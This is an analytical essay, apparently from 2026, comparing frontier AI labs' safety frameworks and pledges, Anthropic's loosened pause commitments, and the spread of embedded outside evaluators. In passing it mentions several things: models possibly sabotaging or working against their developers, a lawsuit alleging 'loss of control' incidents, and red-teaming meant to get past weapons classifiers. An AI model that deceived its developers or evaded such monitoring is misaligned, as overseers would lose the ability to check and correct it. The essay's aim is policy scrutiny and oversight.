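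| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
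| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions, while four companies' grades fell. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst grades. Six months later Meta had moved ahead of the other two, partly because it had a more detailed framework and rewarded people who find flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which for the first time did not return the institute's survey.

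Small differences can change a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Meta would have stayed at D had it scored 0.03 points lower. The panel also gained a member, and the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents. The changes over the half-year are therefore weak evidence of a trend, and they don't show the weaker companies closing in on Anthropic.

The longer record is more favourable to the leading labs, and some followers have moved towards Anthropic. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's summary of the first edition, in which Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four companies got D+ or lower. Since then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have risen to a C and Meta to a D+. Z.ai and xAI, which were also graded in the first edition, are still near the bottom.

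Companies can also converge because the leaders get worse. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The last two columns of the table allow a rough comparison of what companies promised and what they did, because the risk assessment grade covers tests they have carried out. Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored slightly higher on their written frameworks than on their testing. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher on testing, and OpenAI got the same grade for both. No company's two grades differ by more than two steps, so a company with a poor framework is unlikely to have an excellent testing programme that the experts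 could see.

The index and SaferAI's study both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as the strongest among the leading labs. The two results are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for that part of the index, though its own experts chose the grades. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and the index's indicators include whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both without its models being any more dangerous.

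### Whether companies kept their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested promises against conduct more directly. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

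The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Apple was last with 13%, and the other five were between about 37% and 47%. The averages also varied a lot by type of promise:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
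| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because a company that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking such models' output. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%. The bottom row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full credit in another.

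Companies were best at keeping promises that also helped them sell products. All sixteen published information about what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as zero, so a low score can mean secrecy as well as a broken promise. This makes the low score for protecting model weights harder to interpret, since a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

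The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance, but companies that already took safety seriously were also more likely to join. Existing differences between companies may also explain why the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House wanted, in which case keeping their promises required little change.

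Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's, and their rankings are similar (rank correlation of about 0.86). Companies that write more detailed frameworks also tend to have more public evidence of keeping their White House promises. But both studies reward companies for publishing a lot, and Wang's team used safety frameworks as part of its evidence. The correlation would be more convincing if one of the studies had used inspections.

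### Whether companies follow their frameworks

There is much less evidence on whether companies follow the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues give one clear example of a company that didn't. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they would strengthen safeguards as their models became more dangerous, and in 2025 they reported adding extra protections against biological weapons. This suggests that they kept their promise, but the evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

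Companies themselves may not know how well their rules work. Bengio and colleagues describe an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Other research found that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. A company without such a system could follow its framework exactly and not notice that a safeguard had stopped working.

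Outside audits would help, but few companies have firmly promised them. G42 committed to an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised an outside review roughly once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every required report without judging whether the conclusions were right.

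## Policies revised under competition

A company whose practice falls short of its policy can change the practice or the policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, usually with notes on what it changed. These versions and notes are the best available record of which promises Anthropic gave up and how often it blamed its competitors.

### The original promise to pause

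In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level of danger. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

To carry out this promise, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts a better training method as if it were extra computing. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would then have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test, or two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training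 and check whether the warning was a false alarm. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Two passages in Anthropic's policy dealt with other developers. The first said that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would have to consult governments first, and AI would have to be able to help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards wouldn't have qualified. The second, a footnote, said that Anthropic would measure its model's risk against a world with no other advanced AI, so a rival's dangerous model wouldn't justify a dangerous model of its own. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

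### What Anthropic loosened, and why

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it had a much wider exception. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, quote a new footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

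This is a competitor clause, which lets a firm relax its safeguards if its rivals don't have comparable ones. The 2023 exception required a rogue state and an approaching catastrophe, while the 2024 one required only a competitor with a similar model and weaker protections. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, 16 months before the company dropped the pause.

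The clause was one of several changes. The table below lists the main requirements that Anthropic had loosened by version 3.4 (July 2026). Most of the reasons come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Before | After | Main reason | About competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at least every three months | Every six months | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | No |
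| 2.0 | A sixfold safety margin | Rough estimates | Nobody could calculate the margin reliably | No |
| 2.0 | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception when a rival has weaker safeguards | A rival might pass a threshold unprotected | Yes |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Review all thresholds at each upgrade | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | No |
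| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the larger danger | No |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Recommendations for the whole industry | The least careful developers would set the pace | Yes |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with ordinary clearance see full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | The reports contain sensitive information, and the company is growing | No |

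Only two of the seven changes refer to competitors, but one of them is by far the largest. Some of the others followed from experience. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It changed both requirements in the new version.

The stated reasons probably understate the role of competition. Whether a test takes too long depends on the schedule, which competitors help to set. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect. Its explanation about insiders may well be right, but a company with no rivals could have waited until it could also protect models from its own engineers.

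Some of the revisions made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons work by moderately resourced states. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. These additions burden the lab much less than a pause would.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Two rows from the current version show how far apart the two can be:

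| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research into better security, monitor all important AI development inside the company, test models' alignment, publish reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states can't misuse or steal the model, and that malicious insiders can't either |

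Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first row by itself, but it makes no such promise for the second. The recommendation in the second row would probably require what the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

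The timing of version 3.0 looks bad for Anthropic. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, so it can't have been just a reaction to Opus 4.6.

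### What Anthropic promised instead

The largest addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic has released and the riskiest ones it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little danger because those competitors already have similar ones. This is called a marginal risk argument. The 2023 footnote ruled out this reasoning, while version 3 allows it under certain conditions. Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to get governments to regulate. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve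 the report. These conditions make the argument visible but don't limit how often Anthropic can use it.

The second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals with target dates. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Neither sounds hard. A third, harder goal was to build an internal method at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A company can evidently finish demanding safety work without threatening to halt its own training, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

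The third addition is a set of promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
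| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic still promises to pause, but only when it is far ahead or has strong evidence that all competitors have good safeguards. Neither promise applies if one close competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous position in several of the formal race models. The "all competitors" condition is also hard to meet. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of having strong evidence of good safeguards at each, it would have strong evidence for all five only 33% of the time.

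The burden of proof has also shifted, so uncertainty now favours going ahead instead of stopping. In 2023, a warning from a test was enough to stop training until someone showed the warning was false. Now Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and companies keep much of that evidence secret.

"Highly capable" is also a high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the pace of progress. If effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Neither promise to delay applies to less capable models, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

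Anthropic's promise to match another lab's better safeguard is the closest the policy comes to putting a race to the top in writing. If every lab made and kept the same promise, an inexpensive improvement at one lab would spread to all of them, but an expensive one would not, because the promise covers only what Anthropic could do at similar cost.

### The reasons for the change

When it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic said that the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards but had failed to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. It gave biology as an example. Claude passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long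 that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

Anthropic had also hoped governments would act once models reached the thresholds. Instead, it says, politics moved towards competitiveness and growth. Its doubts about meeting the later safeguards on its own are easiest to understand in the case of security. RAND says its highest security level, meant to withstand the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible".

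Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to one. His reasons for the rewrite include the old rules' effect inside the company. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop for years, the people assessing the model are under great pressure to find that it hasn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

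He also thinks impossible goals make poor targets. Staff had worked urgently towards the ASL-3 safeguards because they could see how to reach them. For the next level, they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

His third reason is that, while the evidence is ambiguous, he expects a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He doesn't see the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, too, each side does best by cutting corners while its rival is careful, so this alone doesn't rule one out. A bargain would be impossible only if these companies preferred a race even to a pause that everyone joined, and outsiders have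 little evidence on whether they do.

So competition was one of several reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which it stops and careless developers carry on, "has not yet arisen". The rewrite is therefore evidence of what one company expected competition to do, rather than an example of a company giving up after it paused and lost ground.

### When a lone pause would raise the total risk

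Anthropic's argument could be right, but it needs several things to be true. Let a be the risk of catastrophe that a pause would remove from Anthropic's own models, and r the risk from everyone else's. If Anthropic's research, example and political influence keep other labs safer, and a pause would weaken them, r might rise by some fraction k. But a pause might also alarm governments or take the pressure off competitors, and so cut r by a fraction s. Small risks roughly add up, so the pause raises the total risk when

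(k − s) × r > a.

Suppose r is 8% and a is 2%. The pause then makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from other labs by more than a quarter, after subtracting any good it does. That threshold falls to a sixteenth if a is 0.5% and rises to half if a is 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show a problem for Anthropic. Its argument is most convincing when its own models are fairly safe, and the original promise required a pause only when they weren't. The problem shrinks if competitors' models become dangerous at the same time, because r then rises along with a.

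The size of k depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Under the 2023 plan, customers would have kept their existing models during a pause while staff built the missing safeguards. A lab that did this for two months would probably lose little of its influence. But Karnofsky thinks protecting against state-backed hackers could require stopping for years. A lab that stopped for that long might have no influence left.

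Anthropic has since slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier. Amodei called the delays costly and said they were a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

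The company evidently thought a six-week delay was acceptable even while its competitors kept working. This is good evidence against the idea that any lone slowdown is self-defeating, though it isn't evidence either way about a year-long pause. The delay also shows that a company may do more than its policy requires, since no rule in version 3 seems to have required it. But a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses, which the old promise was supposed to prevent.

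The argument also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other labs safer on balance. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and so encourages other labs to join both races. If Anthropic's best practice is still far too weak, as the post argues, spreading it doesn't make up for encouraging the race to superintelligence. The post also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that isn't in the lead. A lab that fell from first place to second would then lose only part of its influence, which makes k smaller.

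### Whether an honest retreat is better than a hollow promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own account would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and later use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

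They worry mostly about what happens in a crisis. Releasing a dangerous model after promising not to would have caused an outcry and perhaps brought in regulators. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if it called the risk unacceptable and defended the release anyway. A real pause would also have been a credible warning, because a company doesn't give up revenue lightly. But they had never thought a pause likely, so they think the rewrite took away less than it seemed to.

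This is a reasonable judgment about Anthropic, but it overlooks that a promise can be useful even if the company might break it. Employees, journalists and board members can cite the promise when they argue for caution, and the company would need to explain breaking it. Karnofsky's evidence partly supports this. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because staff knew that leaders had publicly declared a goal, and he hopes the Roadmap will work the same way. It might for goals such as better red-teaming, but a list of achievable projects gives employees no grounds to say that training must stop.

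Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither would have been much of a burden. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026 with an outline for legislation that includes mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

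### Whether competitors followed

Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other companies might treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from pause promises, which fits the warning but doesn't show that they were copying Anthropic. All four companies faced the same competition and political climate, and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

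The additions are harder to copy, and their adoption by other companies would be better evidence of a race to the top. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier company gave structured explanations of its decisions to go ahead with a model. If others start publishing such reports, the law could also explain the change, since Williams and Freund say California's SB 53 and the European code already require companies to give regulators broadly similar information. A clearer sign of imitation would be other companies promising to match competitors' better safeguards, which Williams and Freund single out as a commitment they should adopt.

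### What employees said about the pressure

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. Amodei signed it, as did chief scientists and co-founders, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

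The statement is useful testimony because many of the signatories presumably own shares in companies that profit from speed. They wouldn't need a government's help if they thought their employers could easily slow down alone. But they risked little by signing, particularly once their own leaders had signed. People who felt no pressure, or didn't mind it, had no reason to sign, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of opinion among lab employees as a whole. The statement also makes only a general request for a slower pace and doesn't identify any safeguard that a lab cut because of a competitor.

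Critics called the statement naive about China, or an attempt to get rules that would suit the largest companies. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The collective-action argument directly answers this last objection if the signatories meant a long halt. It is much weaker for a short halt, as Anthropic showed four months later when it delayed its next model without waiting for anyone.

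## One pledge followed from firm to firm: outside evaluators in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to take in a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. OpenAI promised the same later that day. The companies' safety frameworks had come out months apart, so many things could have prompted each new one. These two pledges came much closer together, and the agreements that followed show how much of the promise each lab kept.

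### From a promise to signed agreements

Amodei made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay arguing that safety work was falling behind capabilities. He wanted every frontier lab to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team such as METR's. The team would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and he called on governments to require it of other labs.

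Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his matching pledge that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Other technology leaders were less specific or less keen. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said a company unsure of a product's safety shouldn't release it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of organisations to control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

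Six days after the pledge, Anthropic named its first evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

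Accenture was an awkward choice for an independent assessor. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator to be independent. One condition, which Accenture doesn't seem to meet, was that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs.

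The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed on 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant part as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This is much weaker than Amodei's promise, because a firm that visited once a year to read documents could count as an external auditor without ever seeing a model in training.

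On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had started work under the stronger version. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
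- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- **Transluce** will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers to fix problems.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but none appears to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. A lack of suitable partners can't explain this for all three, since METR had already worked with Google DeepMind and Meta on pilot risk assessments. So the stronger promise, to embed evaluators, spread to one rival, while several companies adopted the weaker one at once through a government agreement.

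### How the terms compare with the promise

The first column of this table covers only the short passage in which Amodei made the commitment that Altman promised to match.

| | The pledge | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data, documents and staff, with separate terms for each assessor |
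| Duration | "Ongoing" | Began in October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned in 2027 |
| Funding | Not mentioned | METR uses its own donations | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Right to publish | Evaluators report incidents | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
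| Redactions | Not mentioned | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | Apollo must accept redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding because it is unfavourable |

Anthropic's agreement with METR is close to the pledge. The missing information on model architecture could matter to some risk assessments, but METR can still see a great deal and state its conclusions. The company's other evaluators have much less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR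 is in the top tier.

OpenAI's terms are further from the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the four projects are worthwhile and the assessors well chosen, but he says the access is "nothing like employee level". The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

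Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or when sharing it is technically infeasible. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

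The limit on publishing what employees say is more damaging than the redactions. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, so readers will at least know when something important is missing. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an employee described a safety test that managers had ignored, and there was no written record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the employee had described.

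Short visits also handicap outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. They had two days on site at first, and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than that of human researchers. A team that stayed for a year could read more of the material themselves and return to anything that looked odd.

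OpenAI says it designed its procedures, with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It also says, correctly, that the norms for this work have not yet been standardised. Anthropic had made a similar point in September. In remarks quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, and will be able to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It calls this a first phase.

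That is a fair reason to start small, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said when employee-like access would begin. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

### Who counts as independent

Both labs choose who examines them. Goodfire looks the least like an outside inspector, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire has some independence.

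METR has stricter funding rules. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it accepts a large amount of free model use from the companies it assesses. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The funding rules don't cover friendships or shared beliefs. If Sacks is right, METR would be more lenient with Anthropic than with OpenAI, and outsiders could look for this by comparing its reports on the two companies.

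They can only do so if the reports contain enough evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and would give other labs a "roadmap" for going faster.

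McCandlish also says that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the heavy redactions in November don't prove that METR's embedded team will face the same treatment. The redactions still show how much a lab may want to remove when an evaluator gets close to its most valuable information.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

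After OpenAI announced its agreements, all three criticised them publicly. They argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants, and that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in what they could see. He says he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised continuing, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

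Both sides could be partly right. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules on what its staff may tell them, and may dismiss people who break those rules. The researchers may also have a grievance, though Balesni was in a position to see the negotiations himself. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Either way, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over an outside safety project will probably be more careful about what they tell the next assessor.

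### Why OpenAI matched the pledge

Several things besides Anthropic's example could have led OpenAI to make its promise, most obviously the summer's incidents. They embarrassed both companies, and either could have concluded that it needed outside inspectors. But OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, and in August it had given investigators days on site, not permanent desks. The incidents explain why OpenAI was receptive to the idea, but not why Altman promised employee-like access on the same day Amodei did.

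The timing also counts against political pressure as the explanation. The Accord came 17 days after Altman's pledge and was less demanding. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but OpenAI was already negotiating with auditors in October, so the lawsuit can't have started the process. Both companies may have wanted to act before tougher rules they expected, but no government had required the arrangement they promised.

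Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November. Visible outside scrutiny could reassure investors that the company had its risks under control, and any other lab hoping to attract investors would have more reason to announce evaluators so as not to look worse than Anthropic. But investors are also buying a company's trade secrets, which gives a lab more reason to restrict what its evaluators publish.

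Anthropic's example is the best explanation for the timing and content of Altman's promise. He repeated an unusual and specific commitment within hours, and a common cause would have had to affect both companies on the same day. This is clearer evidence of one lab influencing another than anything in the history of safety frameworks, but it is evidence about a promise, which is easy to make. When OpenAI had to give up time, secrets and control over publication, it settled on terms closer to the Accord than to Anthropic's agreement with METR.

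ITPro goes further and says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act. But OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also" support its commitments under the Accord, which is consistent with several motives.

Evaluators such as METR may have carried some of the detailed terms from one company to the other. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits and redactions. The next day, after becoming more flexible in the talks, Anthropic announced terms that let METR criticise redactions publicly. A month later, Apollo had a related right at OpenAI. Safety frameworks may have spread between the two labs in the same way in 2023, when METR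 was advising on them.

### Recruits as messengers

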